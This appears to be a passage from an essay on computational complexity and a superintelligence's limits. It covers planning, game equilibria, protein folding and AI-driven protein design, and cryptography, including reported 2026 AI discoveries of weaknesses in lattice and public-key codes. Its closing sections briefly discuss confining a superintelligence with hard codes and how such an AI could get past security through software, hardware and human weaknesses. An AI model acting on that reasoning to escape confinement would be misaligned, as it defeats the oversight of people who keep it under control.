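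The classical planners ran on a single processor core and often finished within seconds, while the language models needed large clusters of graphics processors. The two also work well together. *Inspire or Predict?* (2025) describes a system that used a language model to help divide large tasks into smaller ones for a classical planner. The system solved over 95% of the problems in three areas, including logistics, though dividing the harder tasks made some plans worse.

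### Hidden information and separate planners

Planning gets much harder when the planner can't see the whole situation. Suppose a truck driver has to cross a region with 20 bridges, any of which may be closed, and finds out about each one only on reaching it. A computer that knew which bridges were closed could find the shortest route almost instantly, but there are 2^20, or about a million, possible combinations of open and closed bridges. The driver may know that a given bridge is open, know that it is closed, or not know, so there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, states of knowledge. A complete plan has to give the next move for each state that could arise, and a detour may be worthwhile just to find out whether a bridge is open. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning with hidden information over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete.

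Planning is harder still when several planners each see different things. Suppose two drivers have to coordinate but can't talk, and each has learned the answers to five yes-or-no questions. Each driver could have learned any of 32 combinations of answers, so each has 2^32 possible rules for choosing between two roads based on the answers, and there are 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19, pairs of rules. The drivers can't work out their rules separately, because one driver's best choice depends on what the other would do in every case the first can't rule out.

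Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2000 that coordinating separate planners is NEXP-complete. NEXP contains the problems whose yes answers a computer can check in exponential time, including everything in EXPTIME. The coordination problem is therefore outside P, and this conclusion doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

The drivers can avoid this difficulty if they can freely share everything they see, because they can then plan as a single agent, which puts the problem back in PSPACE. Copies of an AI could probably share what they know more fully than human teams do, which might make them better at coordinating without having to solve the harder problem. An enemy could remove that advantage by jamming their signals.

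### War, business and supply lines

Generals and companies plan against opponents who hide information, and the board wargame Stratego is a simplified example of this problem. Each player arranges 40 pieces whose identities the other can't see, which allows about 10^33 arrangements. An AI called Ataraxos beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer by 15 games to 1, with 4 draws, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026). One of its neural networks estimates what the hidden pieces are, so its search can concentrate on plausible arrangements. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, say the project cost only a few thousand dollars, while earlier attempts that cost millions had not matched top players.

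Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, suggests that the Stratego-playing system Ataraxos could help with military maneuvers, business negotiations and cybersecurity. Its success shows that a huge number of hidden possibilities doesn't prevent superhuman play. But Ataraxos learned from 163 million games against itself, which was possible because a computer can simulate Stratego quickly and exactly. Nobody has an exact simulator for a war or a price war, where conditions are unpredictable and an opponent may do something that no simulator includes.

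An attacker needs only one plan that works, but a defender who wants a guarantee has to account for every attack. Suppose an army depends on a network of 100 roads, and the enemy can cut any 10 of them. That allows about 1.7 × 10^13 attacks. A fast algorithm can check whether any of them would cut off supplies completely by finding the smallest set of roads that separates the army from its supplies. But finding the 10 roads whose loss would most lengthen the shortest route is NP-hard, and a defender deciding which roads to fortify would have to solve that problem again for each option. A superintelligence could probably defend the network better than a human staff would, but proving its defense was the best possible could still take too much computation.

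### Equilibria

If a Stratego player bluffs too often, the opponent comes to expect it. Game theorists therefore look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by being the only one to change. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and choices has one, if players may choose at random. When two players have exactly opposed interests, linear programming finds an equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of strategies. For games in general, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved in 2005 that the problem is PPAD-complete, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended this to two players. PPAD contains problems that amount to finding another end of a path in an enormous network, given one end. Another end must exist, but the path may be exponentially long, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works. Finding prices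 that balance supply and demand is also PPAD-complete in several standard models of a market. If P ≠ PPAD, a superintelligence could not always calculate these equilibria, but real firms and markets might not reach them either. To do well, it would need to predict what its competitors will actually do, which may be easier.

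## Predicting and designing molecules

Chemistry has no opponent, but its search spaces can be as large as those of games. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 kinds, and it works only once it has folded into the right shape. In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that if each of 100 links could take three positions, the chain would have 3^100 possible shapes, or about 5 × 10^47. Trying ten trillion shapes a second would take about 10^27 years. Fraenkel noted in a paper on folding that a protein nevertheless reaches its final shape in about a second.

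### Folding on a grid

Theorists study folding with the hydrophobic-polar (HP) model, which reduces the 20 amino acids to two kinds. H avoids water and P doesn't. The chain lies on a square grid without crossing itself, and its energy is −1 for every two H's that are neighbors on the grid but not along the chain. Lower energy means a more stable fold. *What is the hydrophobic-polar (HP) model?* gives the chain HPPH as the simplest example:

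```
Folded: energy −1        Stretched out: energy 0

  H · · H                H ── P ── P ── H
  │     │
  P ─── P
```

The dots mark the contact between the two H's. Not counting rotations and reflections, this chain has only five shapes, and only the folded one has a contact. A chain of 100 has about 10^42 shapes.

Deciding whether a chain has a fold with at least k contacts is in NP, because it is easy to count the contacts in a proposed fold. Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues proved the problem NP-complete in *On the Complexity of Protein Folding* (1998). They translated the question of whether a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once into a question about folding. Roughly, the best folds pack the H's into a solid square. A P inside the square reduces the number of contacts, but by less if it sits beside another P. The translation gives each point of the network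 its own pattern of H's and P's, and the patterns of linked points differ in fewer places than those of unlinked points. Lining up the patterns so that neighbors match as well as possible then amounts to finding the round trip. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton independently proved the same result for a three-dimensional grid.

### Choosing a sequence for a shape

Protein designers have the reverse problem. They start with a shape and choose an amino acid for each position so that the total energy between pairs of positions is as low as possible. Pierce and Winfree (2002) showed in *Protein Design is NP-hard* that this problem is also hard. 3-SAT could be encoded in it by making each condition a position, where the choice of amino acid represents which of the condition's three entries to make true. Choosing "a" at one position and "not-a" at another raises the total energy. A sequence with no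 such clashes exists exactly when the formula has a solution. Pierce and Winfree cautioned that their result describes the worst case, and that methods without guarantees might still do well.

Small changes to the question can also remove the difficulty. *On the computational complexity of sequence design problems* analyzes two simplified versions of sequence design, one intractable and one not, and a biologist may have no strong reason to prefer the intractable one. That version fixes the number of water-avoiding amino acids. The other penalizes each one and lets the number vary, and an efficient algorithm solves it exactly.

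### The energy of electrons

Both problems take the forces between atoms as given, but those forces come from electrons, whose behavior is even harder to calculate. Chemists describe electrons by the orbitals they occupy, each of which holds at most two. Fifty electrons, 25 of each spin, can occupy 50 orbitals in about 1.6 × 10^28 ways, and an exact description needs a number for each.

The central task is to find the lowest energy the electrons can have. In general this is QMA-hard. QMA is the quantum counterpart of NP. It contains the problems whose yes answers a quantum computer can check in polynomial time, with a small chance of error, when given a quantum state as evidence. Even quantum computers probably can't solve every instance of a QMA-hard problem quickly.

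Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved such a result in *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory* (2007). Their hard instances need a magnetic field that varies from place to place in a carefully chosen way. *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete* (O’Gorman, Irani and colleagues, 2021) removes the magnetic field but encodes the hard problem in the choice of orbitals. The *OpenAI Math Collection* lists a 2026 paper on the hardness of the continuum version, in which electrons are not confined to a fixed set of orbitals.

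Density functional theory, the most widely used method for calculating electrons' energy, replaces the enormous list of numbers with the density, the average number of electrons at each point in space. One universal formula gives the lowest energy for any density, so a chemist who knew the formula could find the answer efficiently. But Schuch and Verstraete concluded that the formula itself must be QMA-hard to compute accurately. Chemists use approximations to it, and these work well for a great many molecules. *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (2013) points to these "tremendous numerical triumphs" and adds that worst-case results show that a limit exists but not how far away it is.

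### Why proteins fold anyway

Proteins fold without trying every possible shape. Short stretches of the chain tend to settle into coils and strands on their own, which leaves far fewer arrangements to try. If each block of ten links could find its shape independently, ten blocks would need at most 10 × 3^10 (590,490) trials instead of 3^100, plus any needed to fit the blocks together.

Most random amino acid chains have no single stable shape to fold into, and some would get stuck in a poor one. Evolution has filtered out most of these hard instances, because an organism that depended on a protein that folded too slowly or unreliably would leave fewer descendants.

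A protein also doesn't have to reach its lowest possible energy. In prion diseases, a normal protein changes into a very stable shape that it would hardly ever reach on its own. Even an ordinary sequence can misfold if a cell makes it too fast. Predicting a protein's real shape is therefore a different problem from finding its lowest-energy shape, which is the problem the theorems address. If finding the lowest energy would take a computer longer than the age of the universe, the molecule probably won't reach it either.

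### Folding as an argument against superintelligence

Ramez Naam used chemistry to argue against a sudden leap to superintelligence. In posts that Gwern quotes, he observed that a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did when computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet the field's problems are still hard. Even the fastest and least accurate methods take time proportional to the square of a molecule's size, and exact ones take exponential time. He also said that some important cases of protein folding are exponentially difficult, and suggested that designing better minds might be too. Other writers cited the difficulty of folding to dismiss the idea that a superintelligence could design proteins to build molecular machines.

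Naam was right about exact methods. If each extra electron doubles the work, a trillion times more computing power lets a method handle only about 40 more electrons. But one of chemists' most trusted approximations takes time proportional to the seventh power of a molecule's size, so the same increase lets it handle molecules about 50 times as large. Researchers have found a much better shortcut for proteins.

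### What AlphaFold did

Since 1994, researchers have tested structure prediction in a contest called CASP, in which entrants predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In the 2020 contest, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 placed the proteins' backbone atoms with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best group. The biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that the organizers felt compelled to declare the problem solved for single protein chains, and he agreed.

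AlphaFold predicts a protein's fold without searching for the one with the lowest energy. It begins by looking up related proteins from other species and aligning their sequences. If two positions tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein. For example, a positive charge at position 20 might attract a negative charge at position 75. A mutation that reverses one charge would weaken the protein, so it tends to survive only in species where the other charge has reversed too.

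A neural network keeps one table for these sequences and another for every pair of positions, and repeatedly uses each to revise the other. The second table has to be geometrically consistent. If position 20 is close to 75, and 75 is close to 130, then 20 can't be far from 130. The network therefore updates each pair using every possible third position, which for a chain of 400 means about 64 million combinations. The number of combinations grows only as the cube of the chain's length. A final part of the network moves and rotates the amino acids into place, and the program feeds the result back into the network to refine it. DeepMind trained the network on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades.

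If P ≠ NP, the folding theorems imply that no fast program can find the best fold of every HP chain. AlphaFold is consistent with this because it has a different task, which is to predict the shape an evolved protein actually takes, to within about an atom's width, using records of how the protein's relatives evolved. To forecast AlphaFold's success, someone in 2014 would have needed to know how predictable such proteins are, and the theorems don't establish that. AlphaFold doesn't refute anything Naam said about protein structure, since he didn't predict that it would stay unsolved. But its success does show that the complexity of a general problem is an unreliable guide to practical difficulty.

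Consistent with this explanation, AlphaFold 2 becomes much less accurate when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences. A superintelligence predicting the structure of an arbitrary new polymer, with no evolutionary history and few measured examples, would not have the same shortcut.

### Designing new proteins

Designers usually want a protein that attaches to a particular target, such as a molecule involved in a disease, and many different proteins will do. They can therefore pick shapes that fold reliably and discard any that look doubtful, rather than handle arbitrary shapes.

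A typical design program starts with random points next to the target and gradually moves them into a plausible backbone. Another program chooses the amino acids, and a structure predictor then predicts whether the chain will fold and attach as planned. Only the most promising designs go to a laboratory. Early projects had to test 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find any that worked.

Anthropic had its Claude models run this whole process. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes giving them the names of 16 targets, a computing budget and 16,000 words of general instructions. The models chose where on each target to attach, installed specialized design programs and picked the final candidates. Of the 1,320 designs with usable measurements, 354 bound their targets, and 14 of 15 targets had at least one design that bound. In a recent open competition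 for one of the targets, RBX1, 9 of 245 new designs bound, compared with 28 of Claude's 90. Claude's best RBX1 design bound at about a twelfth of the concentration that the competition's winner needed.

In November 2026 OpenAI tested how much protein design a general model could do without a specialized program to design the shapes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding for all five targets. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) explains that GPT-6.2 proposed the shapes using reasoning and ordinary code, but specialized models still chose the amino acids and decided which designs to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) compares this rate with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model.

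Antibodies are harder to design because they bind their targets with flexible loops. In *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate*, the Chai Discovery Team (2025) tested at most 20 designs for each of 52 targets. Park, Park and colleagues tested 50 designs for each of eight target sites and found antibodies that worked on seven.

| Designer | Type of protein | Designs tested | Share that bound |
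|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, running specialized models | Small binders | 1,320 | 27% |
| GPT-6.2, with specialized models' help | Small binders | 322 | 10.9% |
| Chai-2 | Antibodies | At most 1,040 | 16% |
| GaluxDesign | Antibodies | 400 | 10.5% |

These percentages can't be used to rank the systems, because the targets and the standards for success differed. Park and colleagues counted only fairly tight binders, with an estimated strength better than 100 nanomolar, while the laboratories testing Claude's designs used concentrations up to 1,000 nanomolar, which also reveal weaker binding. *Latent-X* (2025) gives a fairer comparison, in which its own design model had a higher hit rate than RFdiffusion and AlphaProteo, another specialized model, under identical conditions.

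The average success rate also doesn't show how much results differed between targets. Eighteen of GPT-6.2's 35 successes were on one target, and only one was on the hardest. If each target received about 64 designs, the success rate on the hardest was about 1.6%. At that rate, a batch of 30 designs would have a 38% chance of containing a success, compared with 97% at the overall rate of 10.9%.

Even the lower rate is high for such a large search. A chain of 80 amino acids has about 10^104 possible sequences, and a designer who picked at random would almost certainly never find one that worked. Finding the best sequence is NP-hard, but this made little difference because the designers only needed one that worked.

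### Electrons and motion

Computational complexity may matter more for strongly correlated molecules, including some metal-containing enzymes, in which many arrangements of the electrons are important at once. The usual approximations can fail for these molecules because they start from a single arrangement, which dominates in most other molecules. Strongly correlated molecules are the cases most like the hard instances in the theorems, and chemists hope quantum computers will help with them.

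Ordinary computers are still getting better at these calculations, though. The American laboratory PNNL (2026) reports that a collaboration used graphics processors to solve two chemical structures that chemists had often considered too complex and computationally demanding. The result could help in designing catalysts and magnetic materials. It doesn't establish how widely the same methods will apply, and nobody knows how many of the molecules that chemists care about are close to the worst case.

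Molecular motion is difficult for a different reason, which is the number of steps needed to simulate it. AlphaFold 2 predicts one shape, but many proteins work by switching between several. Simulating the switch means calculating the forces on every atom, moving the atoms slightly and repeating. Each step covers about two femtoseconds, so simulating one second takes about 5 × 10^14 steps. Fraenkel reported that in 1988 a mainframe needed about 150 hours to simulate a nanosecond. At that rate, one second would have taken 17 million years. By 2010 David Shaw's group had built a special machine that simulated a millisecond of a small protein's motion.

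The work grows in proportion to the length of time simulated, not exponentially. But each step depends on the previous one, which limits how much extra processors can help. A superintelligence might find a way to predict the slow movements without calculating every vibration, and no hardness theorem for folding rules this out.

### Missing data and slow experiments

Other difficulties have little to do with computation. Design programs can only roughly predict whether their designs will work. Shanehsazzadeh tested ways of ranking 3,532 earlier designs, of which 391 had bound. The best achieved an average precision of 0.66, where a perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.11. Protein designers therefore still need laboratory tests, whereas a computer can confirm a mathematical proof with near certainty.

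More reasoning doesn't necessarily make up for missing data. When OpenAI's best internal model predicted complete structures from sequences alone, its average score was 0.38 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, according to Faisal. ESMFold2, a program trained for this task, scored 0.93. The general model may improve, but for now, training a specialized network on measured structures helps more with this task than general ability does.

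Much less data exists on what a new molecule does in a whole body. A protein that can bind its target might also bind something else, provoke the immune system or break down before reaching it. OpenAI published no measurements of potency or toxicity for its designs. Simulating a body is possible in principle, but the result would depend on many facts about cells and tissues that nobody has measured and that faster algorithms wouldn't supply.

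Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that a new drug takes 10 to 15 years to go from target discovery to US approval, and that regulators approve only one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials. A superintelligence could reduce failures by choosing better candidates. But a trial that measures how many patients survive for five years still takes at least five years, unless regulators accept an earlier sign, such as a shrinking tumor, instead.

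## Codes built to be hard to break

A protein designer can discard a difficult shape and try another, but a codebreaker has to solve the instance the codemaker chose. The codemaker picks it at random from a set of problems that experts believe to be hard, and can make it larger with little extra computation. Breaking encryption is therefore the clearest candidate for a problem that greater intelligence can't solve.

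A nearly correct answer is also useless. Suppose a lock has ten dials, each numbered from 0 to 9. If each dial clicked on reaching the right digit, a thief could open the lock in at most 100 tries. If nothing happens until all ten digits are right, it could take 10 billion. Cipher designers try to avoid giving any such sign of progress. Decrypting a message with a 256-bit key that has one wrong bit produces gibberish that looks no better than the result of using a completely wrong key. This leaves no signal to guide heuristics that improve a partial solution step by step, as they do for routes.

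### One-way functions

Nearly all encryption depends on one-way functions. A function f is one-way if it meets two conditions:

1. A computer can calculate f(x) in polynomial time.
2. Given f(x) for a random x of n bits, every polynomial-time method has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces the same output. "Negligible" means that for every fixed c, the chance falls below 1/n^c once n is large enough.

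Multiplying large primes is the best-known candidate for a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. The method taught in school multiplies two 300-digit primes in about 90,000 single-digit multiplications, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Using primes matters because three quarters of the products of two random whole numbers are even and so have 2 as a factor.

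Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, but P ≠ NP alone would not guarantee that they exist, because the hard instances of an NP-hard problem might be so rare that a codemaker would never find one. The codemaker also has to produce each hard instance together with its answer, which is impossible in the hypothetical world Impagliazzo called Pessiland.

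In 1978, Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a code that illustrates the difference. It used the NP-complete problem of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. The problem is easy if each number is larger than the sum of those before it, as in 2, 3, 7, 15. A total of 24 must include the 15, because the others add up to only 12. That leaves 9, which must be 7 plus 2.

The receiver keeps this easy list secret and publishes a disguised version. Multiplying each number by 17 and keeping the remainder after division by 31 gives 3, 20, 26, 7. To send the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, a sender adds the first, third and fourth of these and transmits 36. The receiver multiplies 36 by 11, which reverses the multiplication by 17, and takes the remainder after division by 31 to get 24. The receiver then uses the easy list to recover the bits from 24.

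An eavesdropper who sees only the public list and the number 36 has to solve an instance of an NP-complete problem. But disguised easy lists are a tiny share of all lists, and in 1982 Adi Shamir found a polynomial-time method that works on them. The general problem is still NP-complete, but that did not guarantee that these instances were hard.

Theorists would like a code that is as hard to break as the hardest instances of an NP-complete problem. Nobody had found one by 2003, when Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan gave evidence that a broad class of reductions can't provide one.

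### Codes with a shared secret

One kind of encryption needs no assumption about hardness. In a one-time pad, the two sides share a random key as long as the message. To send 417 with the key 952, the sender adds the digits in each position without carrying and gets 369. An eavesdropper who sees 369 can't rule anything out. If the message were 800, the key would have been 569, and each of the 1,000 possible messages matches exactly one equally likely key. In symbols,

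P(message | coded text) = P(message).

Someone who was 80% sure before the interception that the message was 417 should still be 80% sure afterward. A superintelligence that tried every key would only produce a list of every three-digit number. Claude Shannon proved this in the 1940s, and it would remain true even if P = NP. He also proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages. Protecting a terabyte of arbitrary data therefore takes a terabyte of random key, which the two sides must share in advance, keep secret and never reuse.

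Practical symmetric ciphers use one short key for a large amount of data. The most common is AES, the US standard since 2001, whose longest keys have 256 bits. There are 2^256 such keys, or about 1.2 × 10^77. A machine that tested 10^18 keys a second would need about 2 × 10^51 years to try half of them. (Grover's quantum algorithm would reduce the search to about 2^128 steps.)

Energy is another obstacle. Erasing one bit at 3 degrees above absolute zero, roughly the temperature of deep space, releases at least 3 × 10^−23 joules. If testing a key erased only one bit, testing them all would take more energy than 25 billion stars like the sun give off in their lifetimes. Computers that erase nothing could in principle avoid releasing this energy, but they would still have to carry out the steps of each test.

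These figures apply only to trying every key, and nobody has proved that AES has no shortcut. Complexity classes are little help here, because AES, like chess on the ordinary board, has a fixed size. The evidence that it is secure is that experts have tried to break it and failed. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), expects symmetric ciphers to hold up fairly well against AI because their designers deliberately make them messy and hard to untangle.

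AI has made only slight publicly known progress against AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an improved attack on a version with 7 rounds of scrambling, while the full cipher has 10, 12 or 14. Matthew Green calls the attack a modest improvement on work from 2013. It needs about 2^89 operations, and the key's owner would first have to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing. At a trillion messages a second, encrypting them would take more than a trillion years.

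### Factoring and discrete logarithms

AES requires both sides to have the same key already. Public-key methods let strangers agree on one while others listen. For example, Alice and Bob agree openly to use powers of 3 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 17. Alice secretly picks 6 and announces 3^6, which leaves 15. Bob secretly picks 7 and announces 3^7, which leaves 11. Alice raises Bob's 11 to the power 6, Bob raises Alice's 15 to the power 7, and both get 8, which becomes their shared secret.

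An eavesdropper could find the secret by working out which power of 3 leaves a remainder of 15. This is the discrete logarithm problem, and it is easy here only because the numbers are small. Real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits, or replace multiplication with an operation on the points of an elliptic curve. RSA, the other widely used method, depends on the difficulty of factoring a product of two large primes.

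Factoring and computing discrete logarithms could both be easy even if P ≠ NP. A list of a number's prime factors is short evidence for either answer to the question "Does this number have a factor between 1 and k?" If this problem were NP-complete, every unsatisfiable formula would have short evidence that it has no solution, and most theorists doubt that. They therefore don't expect factoring to be NP-hard, and the same reasoning applies to discrete logarithms.

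Mathematicians have already found much faster ways to factor large numbers than trying every possible divisor. For a 2,048-bit RSA number, that method could take about 2^1024 divisions, while the number field sieve, developed around 1990, needs very roughly 2^117 steps. No known theorem rules out a comparable improvement. Shor's algorithm would solve both factoring and the discrete logarithm problem in polynomial time on a large quantum computer, which is why governments had begun replacing the codes that rely on them before AI became a concern.

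Matthew Green points out that public-key codes need a mathematical operation that is easy to perform but hard to reverse, except for someone who knows a secret. People have found only a handful of these, and he thinks too few experts have studied them for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain to be found. Pimpale (2026) also warned in September, in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, that AI might break the assumptions behind public-key encryption.

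### Lattice problems

Most of the new post-quantum codes, which cryptographers designed to resist quantum computers, use lattices. A lattice is a grid of points that repeats in every direction, and the ones in these codes usually have hundreds of dimensions. One hard problem is to find an unusually short arrow from one lattice point to another.

A related problem, learning with errors, is easier to show with numbers. Suppose the secret is the pair 2 and 5, and all results are remainders after division by 17. The codemaker publishes equations with random coefficients and small errors:

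- 3 × first + 4 × second ≈ 10 (the exact answer is 9)
- 6 × first + 1 × second ≈ 16 (the exact answer is 0, which is one step from 16 on a 17-hour clock)

School algebra would find the secret quickly if there were no errors. But each step combines the errors and makes them larger, and in a system with hundreds of unknowns they soon obscure the answer.

To send a bit, someone adds up a random selection of the equations, then adds about half of 17 to the total if the bit is 1. The receiver knows the secret, so they can subtract the exact total and see whether the remainder is close to zero or to half of 17.

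Lattice codes have a theoretical advantage called a worst-case to average-case reduction, which translates the hardest instances of one problem into random instances of another. Discrete logarithms have a simple version of this reduction. To find the unknown power x in 3^x, a solver can multiply by 3^r for a random r, find the power in the result, and subtract r. Because the multiplication turns any instance into a random one, a fast method that worked on even 1% of instances for a given divisor would soon solve them all if repeated with different values of r. The reduction covers only instances that share a divisor.

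In 1996 Miklós Ajtai found a much broader reduction that starts from any lattice of a given dimension. In outline, it works like this:

1. Take many random short steps away from the lattice's points. If the steps are long enough, their endpoints look evenly spread within the lattice's repeating cell.
2. Record the endpoints as a random instance of the code's problem. The instance looks the same whatever the original lattice was.
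3. Give it to a method that breaks random codes. The method finds a small combination of the endpoints that cancels out.
4. Apply the same combination to the original steps. The result is a short arrow between two points of the original lattice.

A method that broke typical codes would therefore find short vectors in every lattice, even the hardest. In 2005 Oded Regev proved a similar result for learning with errors, using a reduction that needs a quantum computer for one step.

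Ajtai's reduction rules out the failure of Merkle and Hellman's code, where the general problem was hard but the codemaker's instances were easy. But the arrows only have to be short to within a factor that grows with the dimension. At the factors such reductions use, short evidence exists for both yes and no answers, as with factoring, so theorists don't expect this problem to be NP-hard either. The reduction shows that typical cases are hard if the worst case is, but nobody has proved that the worst case is hard.

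Most practical lattice codes also give up some of this protection by using structured lattices, whose regularity allows shorter keys. At the lowest security level, the public key for ML-KEM, the US standard for agreeing on keys, is 800 bytes, compared with 9,616 for FrodoKEM, an unstructured alternative. The reductions for structured lattices start only from the worst case among lattices with the same structure, and problems on those lattices might all be easier than problems on lattices in general.

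AI has found weaknesses in structured lattices twice in 2026. In July, Claude found an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, that roughly halved its bits of security. Halving 128 bits of security would cut an attack from 2^128 steps to 2^64. At a trillion steps a second, the attack would take about seven months instead of 10^19 years. Matthew Green notes that the attack only combined well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. Doubling the key size would repair HAWK but make it less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction.

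On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for a broader class of structured lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed, gives the algorithm's running time as n^O(log n), where n measures the size of each structured component and the number of components is fixed. If the running time were exactly n^(log₂ n), doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise it from 2^64 to 2^81, whereas an exponential time of 2^n would rise from 2^256 to 2^512.

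CIRG estimates that the constants are so large that breaking even the smallest version of ML-KEM this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The stronger versions keep n at 256 and add components, and the number of operations grows exponentially with some power of the number of components. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the result doesn't weaken the codes people use now, but cryptographers worry that someone will improve it. CIRG also mentions slightly faster attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

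In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) recalls asking in 2022 why standards bodies didn't accept larger keys in exchange for less structure. He says he never got an answer that fully made sense to him. Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind those lattices.

### The findings of December 2026

Two days after the lattice paper, the US NSA (2026) announced that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to switch to post-quantum codes immediately. The NSA and two other agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat.

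Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed on December 3 that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice paper. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He expected that only governments could exploit it, and the centre kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), the US standards agency, NIST, also issued a statement that day but did not name any algorithms either.

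On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and better software can't remove them. NIST's post-quantum standards use different mathematics and don't have these weaknesses. The companies are withholding their methods and plan to move their own systems to the NIST standards by mid-2027. Those standards replace older public-key systems, which suggests that the weaknesses are in systems of that kind, but neither company has confirmed this.

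The advice to switch is sound, though there are doubts about the new standards. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that Anthropic had said five days earlier that its lattice algorithm lowered the company's "long-term confidence" in two of them. CIRG still recommends switching, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It also suggests combining codes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both.

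Switching to a new code can't protect messages that someone has already recorded. The NSA warns that adversaries are storing encrypted data to read later. A diplomatic cable that must stay secret for 30 years needs a code that will withstand the methods of 30 years from now.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for helping to found modern cryptography, doesn't think its foundations are failing. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that codes earn trust by surviving attacks, and that AI can help people find weak codes and design stronger ones. She wants researchers to disclose dangerous results carefully but not to slow their work, since other countries and laboratories could make the same discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on that.

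These events count against part of Adams's case for confining AI with hard problems. Adams wrote that serious people are mostly not worried that strong AI will make cryptography obsolete, because complexity theory is "an incredibly strong mathematical edifice". That reason is wrong, because complexity theory has never proved that any widely used cipher or public-key code is hard to break. His conclusion may still be right, since cryptography has not collapsed and engineers have replacements ready. But experts had trusted the affected systems, and AI found weaknesses that the experts had apparently missed. Anyone who used such a code to confine a superintelligence would be assuming that it couldn't find weaknesses too.

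### Security beyond the mathematics

Most attackers don't need to solve the hard problem behind a code. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) cites IBM for the claim that human error causes most data breaches. Gwern argues that the exact difficulty of factoring is often one of the least important influences on a system's security.

A security proof specifies what an attacker can see and do, and it covers only attacks within those limits. It might assume that the key is random, that the program follows the design exactly, and that the attacker sees only encrypted messages. Real programs contain mistakes, and real hardware may not behave as its designers intended. The people who send and receive messages must also be able to read them unencrypted, and those people can be careless, dishonest or deceived.

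Suppose an organization has a 2% chance each year of a breach through software, hardware or staff, and a one-in-a-billion chance of a breach through the mathematics of its code. Making the code a million times harder to break would leave the total at about 2%. A superintelligence would probably be better than human attackers at exploiting the other weaknesses, so an unbreakable code might barely slow it down. Defenders could also use AI to find and fix mistakes, and even to prove that a program follows its design, but such a proof wouldn't cover the people who use the program.

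### Guarantees that hold against any intelligence

The one-time pad isn't the only code whose mathematical guarantee holds against any intelligence. In 1979 Shamir described a way to split a secret number between several people. The simplest version draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number, and gives each person one other point on the line. Any two people can draw the line and read off the secret. One person's point fits a line through every possible secret, so even a superintelligence that had it would learn nothing. (The scheme uses remainders after division by a prime, which makes every line equally likely.)

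Lines can also protect a message against forgery. The sender and receiver share two random numbers, a and b, and the sender attaches the tag a·m + b to a message m. A forger who intercepts one message and its tag knows one point on the line, but must guess another to tag a different message. If the prime is close to 2^128, the chance of guessing correctly is about 1 in 3 × 10^38, however intelligent the forger is. Like the one-time pad, the method needs new random numbers for each message.

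No one has proved that AES, RSA, or codes based on discrete logarithms or lattices are hard to break. Reductions can prove that breaking a code is at least as hard as solving some other problem, but the evidence that the other problem is hard is that nobody has solved it. Combining two codes helps if their weaknesses are unrelated, but a practical algorithm for all NP problems would break both.

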